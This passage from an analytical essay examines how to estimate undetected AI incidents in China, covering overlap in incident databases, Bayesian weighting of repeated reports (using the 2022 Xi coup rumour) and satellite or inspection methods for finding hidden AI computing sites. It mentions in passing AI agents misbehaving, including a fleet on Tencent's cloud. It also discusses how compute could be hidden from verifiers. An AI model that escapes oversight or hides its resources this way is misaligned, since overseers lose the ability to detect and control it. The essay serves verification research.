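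There appears to be no published estimate of this kind for AI incidents or for accidents that Chinese officials concealed. The nearest Chinese example concerns ordinary deaths missing from official statistics. *Analysis of death causes of residents in poverty-stricken Areas in 2020* compared routine death records from Liangshan, a poor prefecture in Sichuan, with a 2018 survey that looked for unreported deaths. It used a version of the formula that adds one to each count to correct for small-sample bias. That version would put the total in the example above at 97. Surveyors can ask relatives about a death years later, but they have no comparable group to ask about an AI incident.

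*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted 905 entries in one list of AI incidents, AIAAIC, and 657 in another, the AI Incident Database, on 5 May 2024, but it did not give the number that appeared in both. An overlap of 500 would imply a total of about 1,190 incidents, including those on neither list, while an overlap of 200 would imply nearly 3,000.

Even if the true overlap were known, the estimate would probably be too low, because the method assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) judges that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on many of the same news sources. Suppose there are 100 incidents and newspapers cover 50 of them. One list includes 40 of those 50 and the other includes 30. On average they will share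 24, and the formula gives (40 × 30) ÷ 24 = 50, which is the number of incidents the newspapers covered and leaves out the other 50.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures to American investors, warns that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. The bias is likely to be worse for China, where censors can keep an incident out of both the databases and companies' disclosures.

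Errors in matching entries have the opposite effect. If a researcher fails to recognise that two entries describe the same event, the overlap between the lists shrinks and the estimated total rises. This can happen with the AI Incident Database, which sometimes puts several related events under one title. The estimate also rises when the lists specialise in different types of incident. Developers' papers mostly reveal internal AI incidents and public scanning records reveal network AI incidents, so a list from each might have no entries in common, and the simple formula would then divide by zero.

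### Several reports, one source

Reports that an incident did happen raise the same problem of independence. Bayes' theorem is easiest to use here with odds, the probability that the incident happened divided by the probability that it did not. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that evidence would be if the incident had happened than if it had not.

If an incident has a 1 per cent chance beforehand, or odds of 1 to 99, and a report of it is ten times as likely if it happened as if it did not, one report raises the odds to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 per cent. Two independent reports raise the probability to about 50 per cent, and three to about 91 per cent. If three newspapers repeat one witness, the probability rises above 9 per cent only to the extent that the newspapers checked the witness's story. That is why it mattered in 2003 that Susan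 Jakes heard the same account of SARS from a doctor's relative who had no part in Jiang Yanyong's letter.

In September 2022 a false report of a coup in Beijing spread around the world through repetition. Xi Jinping had not appeared in public since returning from a summit in Uzbekistan on 16 September. CyberScoop's *How ‘China coup’ tweets went viral* traces the story to an exiled Chinese journalist's speculation on Twitter about mass flight cancellations. A Chinese YouTube personality and a media network repeated it, and it eventually reached one of India's most-watched news channels. According to Dikshit in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, Jennifer Zeng, a blogger in New York, had translated into English rumours that had been circulating in Chinese since 21 September. By then the rumour was that Xi had been arrested at the airport and that retired leaders controlled his guards.

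Drew Thompson, a former Pentagon official, checked the Twitter feed of the journalist Zhao Lanjian, where the story seemed to have started. Firstpost's *Explained* reproduces his conclusion that Zhao had attributed the cancellations to Covid and military reasons and had written nothing about Xi or a coup.

More and more people repeated the claim anyway. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, blamed an inauthentic campaign by Indian accounts, helped by several television channels. VOA Chinese (2022) cites an intelligence analyst who found that accounts with very few followers were important in spreading the rumour in English. South China Morning Post's *Anatomy of a debunked China coup rumour* points out that Newsweek quoted the well-known Indian politician Subramanian Swamy, who was himself passing on the rumour. The story still had no witness, and ThePrint reports that James Palmer, a deputy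 editor at Foreign Policy, wrote that there was "absolutely no sourcing".

Xi's absence added almost no separate support to the coup rumour, because quarantine rules would have caused it anyway. *China President Xi Jinping is still in power, despite coup rumors* (Cercone, 2022) reports that travellers returning to China had to spend seven days in a quarantine hotel and three at home, and that Xi reappeared on 27 September, eleven days after his trip.

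The lack of confirmation from foreigners in Beijing was better evidence, and it counted heavily against the coup rumour. ThePrint noted at the time that the international media had largely not reported the story. Many foreign diplomats and reporters live there, and it would have been hard for all of them to miss a coup for a week. No comparable group of foreigners observes a developer's training runs, so a lack of reports would be weaker evidence that no AI incident had happened.

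The same check applies to AI incidents. Newspapers in several languages covered the fleet on Tencent's cloud, but most articles were based on the Swarmchasers' findings. Tencent's statement corroborated those findings far more than another twenty articles would have.

### Numbers for hidden computing sites

Researchers who design international AI agreements have tried harder than incident researchers to work out what outsiders would miss, but most of their figures concern chips and buildings.

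Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. They rely on an image classifier that found every site above that size in its sample and none of the four below it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold rests on a single analysis and assumes that nobody is hiding the site, and that they cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that hiding 100,000 chips underwater is feasible only under demanding conditions, mainly because the hardware needs so much maintenance. Underwater microphones might detect the repair work.

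In its *Plan A*, a scenario for a joint agreement on AI, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, has estimated how much China could hide from the United States. According to a reader's comment that quotes the estimate on the group's post *Plan A*, a competent Chinese effort that started a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without leaving "unambiguous evidence", with 80 per cent confidence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) puts the share of existing chips that inspectors could track down at 98.5 per cent. The chance of discovering a particular secret project could be much higher or lower than that share.

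Other proposals assess their methods without estimating how likely they are to succeed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates each method's feasibility, and considers spies, leaks and interviews highly feasible within a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining satellite images and social media posts with inspections of suspect sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) ranks 28 mechanisms by informally weighing their costs and benefits. Scher also cites a finding that about half of the innovations used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, and considers clusters that small effectively undetectable.

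Arms control has a longer record, but it too leaves out any violation that nobody discovered. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports no known major failures in the systems for monitoring the main missile treaties. An older system for inspecting declared nuclear sites repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although every weapons programme involved came to light or ended before it produced a bomb.

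None of these figures is the chance of detecting an AI incident, because an incident can happen without a hidden building. The ones that DeepSeek and the ROME team described happened on the developers' ordinary machines. Some of Scher's 28 mechanisms would come closer to detecting one, because they put full-time auditors inside AI companies and require automated review of code and experiment logs. He designed them to catch banned research, but an auditor who reads those logs might also find a misbehaving agent. These mechanisms would need an agreement that lets foreign inspectors in, and China and the United States have agreed only to talk.
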